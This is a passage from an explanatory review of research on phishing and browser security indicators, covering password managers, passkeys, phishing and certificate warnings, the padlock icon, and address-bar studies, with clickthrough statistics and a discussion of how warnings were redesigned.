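Users may then find an innocent explanation, as the subjects of the toolbar study did. They might decide that the password manager has failed to recognise the page, then copy the password from the manager and paste it into the fake site. Anliker and colleagues found that attackers can also imitate the password manager's own window. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) warns that a malicious or compromised site can manipulate the real window of a browser extension to obtain sensitive information. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant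 To Be Secret* (2025) reports that even on the right site, a malicious script or another extension can read a password after the manager has filled it in.

Passkeys replace passwords and work like the security keys that Bank of America accepts, but a phone or computer can also store them. The user has nothing to type into a fake window, so the password theft in Jackson and colleagues' scenario fails even if the user doesn't notice the fake.

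A passkey does not protect a computer already running malicious software. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) describes a browser extension that requested a login to the bank Chase while the user was logging in to the programming site GitHub.

A fake site can also skip the login. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) describes a site that pretends a passkey login has succeeded, displays a copy of the user's account page and then asks for personal information as a supposed security check. The simplest version needs no malicious software and never uses the passkey. Because the site doesn't request a password or a passkey signature, the user's software can't stop the attack by withholding them, and the user must again judge the site by what is on the screen.

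## Phishing and certificate warnings: from the laboratory to millions of browsers

A password manager can refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site, but it can't stop someone from typing the password by hand. Browsers can cover the whole page with an active warning, which the user must respond to before the page will open. Such a warning is much harder to overlook than a missing padlock, so researchers have mostly studied whether people understand, believe and obey it.

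Browsers display a phishing warning when a site is on a list of known phishing pages. The list very rarely includes harmless sites, so obeying the warning is almost always right. Certificate warnings are less reliable. They appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the server named in the address. The cause may be someone intercepting the connection, an expired certificate, or a badly configured server, and the browser usually can't determine which.

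### Fake emails after real purchases

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested phishing warnings on 60 people who thought the study was about online shopping. Each participant bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an electronics seller on eBay, using their own credit card and email account. They received $35 to cover the purchases and their time.

After each purchase, while participants filled out a paper questionnaire about shopping, the experimenter sent them a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop they had just used. The email threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The experimenter then asked them to check their email to make sure the order was ready to ship. The links led to copies of the shops' login pages at amazonaccounts.net and ebay-login.net, which the researchers had arranged for the browsers to treat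 as known phishing sites.

Firefox 2 displayed an active warning over a dimmed copy of the site. Internet Explorer 7 had two phishing warnings. The active one filled the page and recommended closing it. The passive one was a small box that gave no advice, and users could only dismiss it. A control group used older browsers that displayed no warning.

| Warning | Participants | Followed a phishing link | Entered personal information |
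|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning had no measurable effect. The active warnings protected 30 of the 39 people who saw them, or 77% (the paper reports 79%). The abstract reports that 97% of participants fell for a phishing message, but this counts everyone who clicked a link, including those who then obeyed a warning and left.

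Firefox's warning did significantly better than Internet Explorer's active one. But the researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Twenty people are also too few to show that a warning always works. Even if 17% of Firefox users would ignore it, a group of 20 could plausibly include none of them.

The 90% in the control group is not a typical success rate for phishing. Few real phishing emails arrive minutes after a purchase from the shop they imitate, while someone sits behind the recipient waiting to move on. The researchers wanted a convincing attack because people who recognized the email as fake would never have reached the warning.

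### Where each warning failed

Egelman and colleagues analysed the results with a model from general research on warnings, including product warnings. In this model, a warning can fail if people don't notice it, don't attend to it long enough to read it, don't understand what it means and what to do, don't believe it, or don't want to act on it. The researchers watched participants, listened to them think aloud and questioned them afterwards to find out how far each person had got through these stages.

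| Number of participants who | Firefox, active | Internet Explorer, active | Internet Explorer, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a warning | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Read one completely | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Said they had seen it before the study | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Understood what it meant | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Understood their choices | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Obeyed it | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower totals for the two rows about understanding, so those figures are approximate.

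The passive warning often failed at the first stage because participants didn't notice it. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing by then dismissed it with the next keystroke. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the password box, and two of them missed it on both sites. These failures were due to inattention, but the design made them likely. Some participants who did notice the warning could tell that it was about security but didn't know what to do.

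The active warning in Internet Explorer got everyone's attention, but many people mistook it for a routine certificate warning. The browser displayed a similar page for expired and self-signed certificates, and half of the group said they had seen the warning before, often on sites they trusted. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Across all the groups, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it.

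Others overrode the warning. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it, which counts as overriding if they knew what the warning meant. The other three trusted the warning but continued anyway. One reasoned that the problem couldn't be very bad if the browser still let people continue.

Some people stayed safe even though they understood little of what was happening. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning, returned to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before concluding that the site was broken. About a third of those who obeyed a warning thought that Amazon or eBay would cancel their order. The researchers asked 25 people where the fraudulent links had come from, and only three realised that the sender had nothing to do with either company.

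The warnings also led some people to check other signs. Eleven Firefox users went back to the email or looked at the address bar, and several noticed that the address was wrong. Four Internet Explorer users also checked but were reassured. One of them decided that amazonaccounts.com was a genuine Amazon address, getting both the domain's ending and its owner wrong.

### Certificate warnings at a bank and a library

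*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine et al., 2009) reports a survey of 409 people about certificate warnings, followed by a laboratory experiment with 100. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises both. Fewer than half of the survey respondents said they would continue past the warnings in Firefox 2, Firefox 3 or Internet Explorer 7, and fewer than half could accurately explain a certificate warning in their own words. Some thought the warning was about viruses, and one felt safe because "I use a Mac".

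In the laboratory, participants had to look up information on the websites of their bank and a university library, and a certificate warning appeared each time.

| Warning | Continued to the bank | Continued to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

The experiment had 20 people per warning, so the gap between the bank and the library is one or two people in each row. Yet a warning at a bank deserves much more attention. The customer has more to lose, and a bank is less likely than a library to have let its certificate expire, so the warning is more likely to be real. However, some of Sunshine and colleagues' participants thought attacks were less likely on banking sites.

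The researchers also designed two warnings of their own. One first asked people what kind of site they were trying to reach, and their answer determined how severe a warning they saw. The new warnings worked better than the existing ones overall, but many people still continued to the site.

Firefox 3's warning stopped more people than the other two browsers' warnings, partly because it was hard to get past. Some participants could not work out how to continue, so they asked to switch browsers. They count as having obeyed the warning, although they were trying to ignore it.

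Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group. At the bank's site, 80% continued past the warning in Firefox 3.5 and 72% past the one in Internet Explorer 7. But in the exit survey, 46% said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Patrick had suspected the same of participants in the SiteKey experiment. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had inflated the click-through rates in both their own study and the original.

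### Twenty-five million warnings

By 2013, many security experts believed that people ignore warnings almost automatically. Akhawe and Felt tested this belief on ordinary browsing, using statistics that some Chrome and Firefox users allow their browser to send to its maker. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013. Some were malware warnings, which resemble phishing warnings but concern sites that spread malicious software.

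| Type of warning | Clickthrough rate in Firefox | Clickthrough rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed most of the warnings in five of the six cases. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, the most common of the six. The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is the least certain because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all seen by people testing a pre-release version.

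Akhawe and Felt give two reasons why the laboratory studies had produced so much worse results. First, browser makers had replaced many of the warnings that those studies tested, sometimes because of the studies. For example, a full-page warning had replaced the small dialog box that 15 of Dhamija and colleagues' 22 participants dismissed. Second, participants were under pressure to finish their tasks. The laboratory result closest to the field data comes from Schechter and colleagues, who found that 36% of bank customers ignored a warning page when their own accounts were at risk.

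The field data also have limits. The browsers did not record which site a warning was about, so nobody can tell how many of the certificate warnings came from real attacks. People who share statistics with a browser maker may worry less about privacy than others. Someone who turned back at a warning may have understood the danger or switched to another browser.

Firefox's certificate warning also looks more effective than it should compared with Chrome's, because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site and Chrome at that time did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who obeys the warning on one site but visits a second site nine times despite its warning. In Chrome, this person sees ten warnings and ignores nine, a clickthrough rate of 90%. In Firefox, they see only two and ignore one, a rate of 50%.

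Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, with no option to continue. The published rates leave out these warnings, which made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome users would have obeyed all of them, the omission alone could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Surprisingly, people who probably know more about computers clicked through phishing warnings more often. In Firefox, users clicked through 35% of these warnings on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, compared with 9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Egelman and colleagues had noticed a similar trend among their Internet Explorer users. Perhaps experts override warnings more often because they trust their own judgment or are curious about the site, but we can't tell from the browser statistics.

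Small choices show that at least some users were thinking. Before continuing to a site with a bad certificate, Firefox users had to confirm a final dialog, which had a checkbox, ticked by default, to remember the decision permanently. Users unticked it about a fifth of the time, and they turned back from the dialog 15% of the time. But they rarely sought an explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

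### Redesigning Chrome's warning

The gap between the browsers suggested that Chrome's warning might be worse designed. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* by putting a copy of Firefox's certificate warning into Chrome. Over ten days in August 2013, randomly chosen Chrome users saw the usual warning or one of six others, and the researchers recorded 130,754 warnings.

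Showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning reduced the clickthrough rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. Since everyone was using Chrome, the design must have caused the difference. The researchers estimate that the design, including Firefox's final dialog box, which they did not copy, accounts for a third to a half of the gap between the two browsers' clickthrough rates.

They also tested which feature of Firefox's warning was responsible. The warning included a picture of a guard, and other research had suggested that people behave better when they feel watched. But removing the guard from the copy made no difference, and adding a policeman to Chrome's own warning did not help either. A picture of a criminal lowered the rate by just over one percentage point. Of the people who took the first step towards the site, 98% also took the second, so the extra click stopped very few.

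Chrome's designers then wrote a new warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that they wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, at least to obey it. The old text was about a certificate issued by an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. A standard readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

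The researchers tested understanding with short online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The two choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, and that the computer might get malware. Guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers. With the old text, 38% answered correctly, and the new text raised this to 49%.

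Participants also chose from a list what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. They overestimated the danger, so feeling safe is unlikely to be why so many people ignored the old warning.

The new design also steered people towards leaving by making the button for that bright blue and hiding the link for continuing until the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment in the summer of 2014, the researchers tested the text and the design separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome.

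| Text | Design | Obeyed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by about one point, which could be chance. The new design added another 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Adherence rose much more than comprehension did.

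This was a clear success if the aim is to keep people away from dangerous connections. It is harder to say that their decisions improved, since some may have left because they did not find the hidden link, as happened with Firefox 3 in the laboratory. Felt and colleagues could not count these people directly, though they found no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre.

### Newer evidence

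Mozilla has since redesigned Firefox's certificate warning as well. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) lists among its goals understanding, adherence and the commercial aim of stopping people from switching to another browser when they saw an error. The commercial aim implies that someone who obeys a warning in one browser may open the same site in another. Mozilla reported that the redesign met its goals.

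These changes make the 2013 clickthrough rates a poor guide to what people do now, and the more recent research is on a much smaller scale. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of research on phishing training, describes a three-month experiment with 1,218 participants that Abbasi and colleagues published in 2021. They tailored phishing warnings to each employee, using a model that predicted how susceptible that person was. Employees who received the tailored warnings made between a third and a sixth as many transactions as the comparison groups. This supports the older finding that phishing warnings can work, but the experiment measured the benefit of tailoring, not the share of warnings that people obey.

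*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports how a few adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responded to a certificate warning, in some cases with help from a relative or supporter. Five chose "Back to safety" and nobody continued. One took the warning's icon to mean that he should not look at the page. Another chose the safe button after her mother read both button labels aloud. The result shows that people can find the safe option without following a technical explanation, but not what these participants would do at home, since they had little reason to insist on opening the site during a study.

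### Habituation

People may stop paying attention to a warning they see often, an effect researchers call habituation. Egelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Amer and Maris in which people who had seen a Windows warning several times began to dismiss it without reading it. They kept doing this when a similar warning appeared in a different situation, and paid attention again only when they saw a more alarming one.

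Akhawe and Felt looked for the same effect in Chrome by timing people's decisions. They compared three certificate errors: an issuer the browser does not trust, a domain name that does not match the site's, and an expired certificate.

| Error | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Clickthrough rate | Time within which users had clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
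| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People ignored the most common error most often and most quickly, as habituation would predict. Across all errors, 47% of those who continued had decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, 1.5 seconds is enough time to read about six words, and Chrome's warning had several dozen.

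But people can decide quickly without being careless. A site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer usually produces the warning on every visit, so someone who has visited daily for a year already knows what it says. A warning about an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked the day before. Chrome's old warning encouraged people to rely on familiarity by advising them not to proceed "especially if you have never seen this warning before for this site".

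The timings therefore mix two kinds of failure, both of which take less than two seconds. Some people are inattentive and click without registering which warning they are seeing, even though it fills the page. Others recognise the warning but override it because they remember that the site has always been fine.

Most people also saw certificate warnings too rarely to become strongly habituated to them. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw at most one a month in 2014. In Akhawe and Felt's data, which covered roughly a month, browser installations that showed any warnings averaged about 3.7. Any habituation to Chrome's certificate warnings is therefore likely to be worst among the minority of users who see them regularly. But people also see other pop-ups and notices, and *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) concludes that those who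 get used to ignoring warnings in one context may also ignore them in a similar one.

One remedy is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance so that people do not learn to dismiss it by sight. *APOLLO* (2024), which describes a tool for detecting phishing emails, recommends combining these changes with an explanation of what is suspicious about the message. Changing a warning's appearance can restore attention, but it does not give people a reason to believe warnings after false alarms.

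### Why people continue

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after a real warning appeared in their own browser, to find out what they were thinking, which timing data can't show. They had less time to forget or invent a reason for their response than the people interviewed in the toolbar study.

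The researchers found that people obeyed or ignored warnings for many reasons, which varied with the situation. They say that no single failure, including habituation, dominated. They conclude that further progress depends on correcting many small misunderstandings, each tied to a particular context.

This finding weakens the popular explanation that people click through warnings simply because they have seen too many. It does not rule out habituation, because people may not know that they acted out of habit and may give a better-sounding reason when surveyed. But the finding fits the browser statistics, in which clickthrough rates varied with the browser, the design and the type of error.

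People sometimes ignore a warning because they have to finish a task. *Effectiveness of a Phishing Warning in Field Settings*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a six-week pilot in which participants had to fill in a survey each week through an emailed link. In two of the weeks, the link led to a simulated phishing site, and a browser extension warned six of the participants when they tried to type there. None of the six closed the page. Only one submitted the correct password, but most of the wrong passwords were typing errors, not attempts to protect the real one. The researchers mainly blamed the compulsory survey and planned a new study in which responding would be voluntary.

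A pilot with six people is too small to establish a rate, but it shows how a field study can put people under the same pressure as a laboratory study if the experimenters require them to visit the site. Employers also create this pressure when they send staff to internal sites with broken certificates.

### When most alarms are false

Ignoring a warning is a mistake only if the warning is likely enough to be right. Phishing warnings nearly always meet that condition, and Akhawe and Felt say their ideal clickthrough rate is close to zero. Certificate warnings are less reliable. Sunshine and colleagues had found that configuration errors triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites.

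Suppose that a browser displays a million certificate warnings and that 100 of them come from real attacks. This number is only illustrative, because the true share is unknown. Suppose also that people are equally likely to continue past a warning whether or not there is an attack.

Under Chrome's old warning, people continued 63% of the time, so 63 of the 100 attacks would get through. Under the new one, they continued 38% of the time, so 38 would. The redesign would therefore stop 25 more attacks, but it would also turn people away from another 25% of the 999,900 harmless connections. That is 249,975 abandoned visits, or 9,999 for each additional attack stopped.

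If each abandoned visit takes a minute of someone's time, preventing one attack takes about 167 hours. That is worthwhile if the attack would have exposed a dissident's messages to the police, but not if it would have exposed someone's library loans. Given these numbers, continuing to a familiar, unimportant site is sensible, even though experimenters would count it as a failure.

Suppose that 99% of a million phishing warnings are correct. At Chrome's 2013 clickthrough rate of 18%, people would continue to 178,200 real phishing sites and only 1,800 harmless ones. In this case a lower rate is better, because a design that steers people away will rarely keep them from a harmless site.

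An attack and a configuration error can produce the same certificate warning, so reading it more carefully would not help users tell them apart. Felt and colleagues suggest that users instead consider how much to trust the network, how well the site is usually run and whether it normally works. A sudden warning on a bank's website over an airport's wireless network deserves more suspicion than the usual warning on a small club's website. In their survey, people rated a hacker as more likely to see a bank balance than a list of films watched, but they may have been thinking about what hackers want rather than which sites have faulty certificates.

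There is also a case for stopping people even when a certificate warning is false. If most visitors turn away, the site's owner has a reason to fix the certificate, and everyone will then see fewer false warnings. But visitors are inconvenienced first, and they can't fix the certificate themselves.

Browser makers can reduce that burden by showing fewer unnecessary warnings. Akhawe and Felt planned to test a version of Chrome that remembered a user's decision about a site, as Firefox already did. Google (2025) applied a similar idea to its newer warning about unencrypted public sites, which appears before the first visit. Felt and colleagues also reserved the red background for phishing and malware warnings, so that people would not confuse them with the less reliable certificate warnings. Internet Explorer users had confused the two in Egelman and colleagues' laboratory study.

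## The padlock: what people thought it meant

A browser shows a certificate warning when its check of a site fails. For most of the web's history, it showed a padlock when the check succeeded. The padlock indicated a secure connection to the named domain, but the domain's owner could still be dishonest.

People who trust a site because of its padlock are not being inattentive, since they have seen the sign. They have misunderstood it.

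### What Chrome users said about the lock

In 2015, Google researchers used a browser extension to survey people about Chrome's security indicators while they were browsing (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016, *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*). When a user opened a suitable page, the extension offered a short survey, which showed a picture of the address bar with the security symbol circled and asked what the symbol meant. The researchers collected 733 answers about the green lock on HTTPS pages and 596 about the white sheet of paper that Chrome then showed on HTTP pages.

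People answered in their own words, and security experts sorted the answers into categories. Some answers fell into more than one.

| What people mentioned about the green lock | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The connection, for example that it was encrypted | 40% |
| Security in general, or a secure site | 36% |
| HTTPS or a related technical name | 34% |
| Identity or certificates | 13% |
| Did not know | 0.6% |

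Almost everyone associated the lock with security, and only about 3% explicitly said it meant the site was trustworthy. But an answer such as "Security, safe, protection" doesn't show what the person thought was safe.

The white symbol was much less familiar. Only 21% of the answers said something was not secure. Another 24% described the menu that clicking the symbol opened, perhaps because people had clicked it after reading the question. About 9% took it for the website's own icon, and 1.5% thought it meant the page was secure.

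These respondents probably knew more than most Chrome users. Many had heard about the survey from technology news sites, and 90% were men. The researchers therefore consider the results an upper limit on how well the general public understood the symbols.

### Choosing a new icon and label

Felt and colleagues then tested 40 icons, made from eight shapes in five colours. They showed pairs of icons to 1,000 people in the United States, asking half the people which icon better indicated a secure connection and the other half which better indicated an insecure one. The lock and the shield did best for a secure connection, but no combination of shape and colour stood out. The researchers kept the green lock, partly because people had already learned to look for it.

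They also tested seven labels with each of three icons, in a survey of 6,462 people. The results for four of the labels beside the green lock were:

| Label | Felt at least somewhat safe about the website | Thought someone might try to install malware |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 69% | 15% |
| https | 68% | 15% |
| Encrypted | 65% | 22% |
| Private | 60% | 24% |

The researchers chose "Secure" because it did well on all their questions and was less technical than "https". But those questions did not test whether people understood the lock. One asked how safe they would feel about the website, and a website's safety depends on much more than its connection. A label could therefore score well by encouraging the misunderstanding the researchers wanted to correct. "Encrypted", which describes the connection more precisely, made people slightly warier.

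The answers about malware suggest the same problem, since an encrypted connection can deliver malware as easily as an unencrypted one. Felt and colleagues concluded that people saw the icons as signs of security in general.

Some browsers made this mistake easier. When the researchers tested several in February 2016, most, though not Microsoft's Edge, showed a neutral or positive symbol on a malicious site after the user had clicked through a warning about it. UC Browser on iPhones showed a green shield on every page, even when the connection was not encrypted.

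### Where the 11% figure comes from

Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Google would replace the lock in Chrome, partly because only 11% of participants in the company's 2021 research had correctly understood its precise meaning. That figure comes from *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), which surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. The title quotes a participant explaining why they trusted a shop.

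Participants saw a padlock and ticked every meaning they thought it had. They most often chose "the website is secure" (74%), followed by "the connection to the website is secure" (70%) and "it is safe to enter data on this web site" (51%). Eleven percent expected only a secure connection, 59% expected a secure connection and other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as protection from phishing.

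Most people knew that the padlock concerned the connection but thought that it covered more, so the 11% figure does not mean that the other nine in ten had no idea what it meant. The figure also reflects strict marking. Anyone who ticked "it is safe to enter data" was counted as having a misconception, whereas Felt and colleagues had put similar remarks in their most accurate category because they took them to mean that nobody could intercept the data. A list of options also prompts people to tick things they would not have thought of themselves. The 30% who did not mention the connection are a clearer sign of misunderstanding.

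Google was already planning to remove the padlock, so similar findings from outside the company are useful. Researchers writing for RTÉ report that some people thought the symbol marked a "trustworthy" or "genuine" website.

### A shop with and without its padlock

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also tested how much the padlock affected trust. Before asking what the padlock meant, they showed participants a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. One group saw the usual padlock, another saw a neutral settings icon in its place, and a third saw no icon.

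| Icon | Would probably continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 23% | 21% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 17% |

The missing padlock put off the people who mentioned it, but most people didn't mention it. Among those who said nothing about the padlock, almost as many said they would have continued with no icon (61%) as with the padlock (63%). The survey had just asked them to judge the shop's security, and people who are busy shopping would probably notice less. What people say they would do is also an unreliable guide to what they do. In the SiteKey experiment, all 63 bank customers entered their passwords with the padlock missing.

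The researchers then showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which stated that the connection was secure. Of the people who had mentioned a missing padlock, 78% now said they would continue, compared with about 20% before. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommend making this panel easy to find because it reassures people. But a secure connection is no evidence that an unknown shop will deliver the goods, so people may have misunderstood the panel's statement in the same way they misunderstood the icon.

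### Logging in for money

Kelley and Bertenthal's *Real-World Decision Making* (2016) tested people's choices with money at stake. The study recruited 214 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded 41 who did not complete the task. Participants visited 16 simulated websites, clicking the login button if they thought a site was secure and the back button if not. They earned a larger bonus for finishing faster.

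On one set of sites, the researchers varied whether the page used HTTP or HTTPS. Participants logged in to 84% of the HTTPS sites and 61% of the HTTP sites. On another set, every page used HTTPS but half had a false domain name, and participants logged in to 85% of the genuine sites and 65% of the fakes.

People could therefore tell the sites apart to some extent, but they logged in to most of the insecure ones even though judging security was their task. The payment rules encouraged this. The penalty was 20 seconds for wrongly rejecting a secure site, but only 10 for wrongly logging in to an insecure one. To earn the largest bonus, people should have logged in unless they were more than two-thirds sure that the site was insecure. People also tend to lose something by refusing to log in outside the experiment, but the penalties don't have this exact ratio, so the 61% does not show how often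 people log in without HTTPS elsewhere.

People were more likely to log in to a fake site if they saw a padlock. In *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, an earlier report of the experiment, Kelley and Bertenthal (2015) put the resulting drop in accuracy at 16 percentage points. The text attaches this figure to the genuine sites, but the surrounding results show that this is a slip. On genuine sites, a padlock raised accuracy by 12 points. People seem to have trusted any site more when it had a padlock.

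Technical knowledge gave only partial protection. The 32 participants who scored at least 80% on the technical questions correctly identified 88% of the secure sites but only 59% of the insecure ones. One question was about the mathematics behind an encryption method, which someone can know without ever checking the address bar.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe another experiment (Ma et al., 2019) in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

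### Padlocks in the wrong place

Legitimate websites also taught people to misread the padlock. For *Reinforcing bad behaviour* (2010), Stebila visited the login pages of 125 popular websites, including 23 banks, in September 2009. Of the 125 sites, 15% showed a picture of a lock in the content area of an encrypted page, and another 5% showed one on an unencrypted page. Among the banks, 70% had a picture of a lock on the page.

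A bank presumably adds the padlock picture to reassure customers, but it also gives them a reason to look for security in the page, which a phisher can control. Felt and colleagues note that several participants in the 2006 study "Why Phishing Works" already thought a lock mattered more inside the page than in the browser's own part of the window.

The browser's real padlock was often missing from sites that people had good reason to use. Of the 125 login pages, 75 (60%) loaded over unencrypted HTTP. Of these 75 sites, 56 also sent the password unencrypted. The other 19, including Facebook, encrypted the password, but users could not know this beforehand without reading the page's source code. An attacker on the network could also have altered the page before the user typed anything.

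Someone who followed the standard advice never to log in without a padlock would have had to give up most of these websites. Ignoring the missing padlock was, as far as users could tell, usually harmless. Only five of the 125 websites avoided all the misleading practices Stebila looked for. Stebila argues that everyday browsing was training people to ignore security indicators, but the study examined websites rather than their users, so it can't show how much people learned from this.

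### Phishing sites with padlocks

The padlock was once some evidence that a site was not a phishing site, because ordinary phishers had trouble getting certificates. Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* gives two reasons why this changed. Several services began issuing certificates for free, and criminals could put phishing pages on legitimate websites they had hacked, which might already have certificates.

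The share kept rising after that report. The security company PhishLabs estimated it at 82.7% for the first quarter of 2021, according to slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues. The most recent figure, reported by SecurityBrief UK, is 95%, from data the security company Zscaler collected between October 2025 and March 2026. Zscaler measured phishing in encrypted traffic rather than counting websites, and it has an interest in a high number because it sells tools for inspecting encrypted traffic. Still, the figure is consistent with Google's 2023 statement that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS.

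If 95% of phishing pages and 97% of genuine pages use HTTPS, a padlock lowers the odds that a page is phishing by only about 2%. A missing padlock raises the odds by about two-thirds, but looking for missing padlocks would catch only 5% of phishing pages.

Teaching people what the padlock means could therefore at most have stopped them from feeling reassured by it, and would not have enabled them to spot these sites.

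The old advice to look for the lock had become potentially harmful. According to the Chromium Blog, by 2023 many organisations, including the FBI, were telling people that a lock does not mean a website is safe.

### Marking the unsafe pages instead

Even as an indicator of encryption, the padlock had a basic design flaw. Users had to notice that it was missing from an unencrypted page, just as they had to notice a missing SiteKey picture. Browsers can always detect whether a connection is encrypted, so they can display a warning on unencrypted pages instead.

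Felt and colleagues proposed the words "Not secure" for this purpose. In their survey, 58% of people said they would leave an HTTP page with this label, compared with 38% when the label was "http". The researchers did not assume that people would actually leave. They also worried about frightening people away from the web, and planned to introduce the label gradually, starting with Chrome's private browsing mode.

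If browsers had made this change much earlier, they would have put warnings on most of the web. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, according to the Chromium Blog. People soon stop noticing a sign that appears on most pages, so it makes sense to mark the less common case, which used to be HTTPS and is now HTTP.

Once HTTPS had become the norm, Google planned to replace the lock in Chrome 117, scheduled for September 2023. The new "tune" icon looks like a pair of sliders and opens the same panel of site settings and security information. The panel still shows the lock next to the connection information. On iPhones, where tapping the lock did nothing, Google planned to remove it without a replacement.

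Google had tried the new icon on some users first, and reported that they opened the panel more often and expressed no confusion. In von Zezschwitz and colleagues' survey, fewer people clicked the tune icon (40%) than the padlock (50%). But the survey asked where people would click to learn about a site's security, while Google's users could open the panel for any reason. Their additional clicks on a settings icon don't show that they understood the connection better.

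"Not secure" is still a passive warning that people can overlook. DeBlasio and colleagues consider its timing a more serious problem, because it appears only after the browser has connected and exposed the user's data. It also never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can take over the connection during the initial HTTP request.

Chrome now avoids both problems by warning users and asking their permission before it connects. Thompson and colleagues announced the plan in October 2025, and Google then turned the warning on in two stages, first for the more than a billion people using Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing and then for everyone. Users can still turn it off.

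Google tried to keep the warning rare. It does not appear for private addresses, such as those used to set up a home router, because their owners cannot easily get certificates and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Excluding these addresses raises the HTTPS share from 95% to 98% on Windows and from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that Chrome also stops asking about a site once the user has approved it, unless the user then stays away for at least two weeks.

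In an early trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. According to Google's figures from the rollout, quoted by Pogorelec, nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warnings are even less common on phones.

These numbers suggest that few people will see the warning often enough to get used to it. They do not measure how many people turn back or how many attacks the warning prevents. Most of these warnings will be false alarms, as with certificate warnings, so people may learn to ignore them. The warning never appears on phishing sites that use HTTPS, where Chrome shows the same tune icon as it does for a bank.

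## The address bar: eye tracking, highlighted domains and field experiments

Now that phishing sites use HTTPS too, the domain name is the main part of the address bar that still distinguishes them from the sites they imitate. It helps only people who look at the address, find the domain name in it and recognise whose it is. Researchers have tested these steps separately.

### Where people look

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where on the screen a person is looking, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, tracked people's eyes as they browsed normally, and again after priming them to think about security. According to Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, nobody looked at the security indicators during normal browsing. Once primed, two-thirds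 looked at the lock, but few clicked on it to learn more. People also stopped looking for security information once they had signed in.

Most participants could find the lock when they had a reason to, so they had missed it earlier largely because they weren't paying attention. People may be more careful than the experiment suggests, because participants handled information that was not their own.

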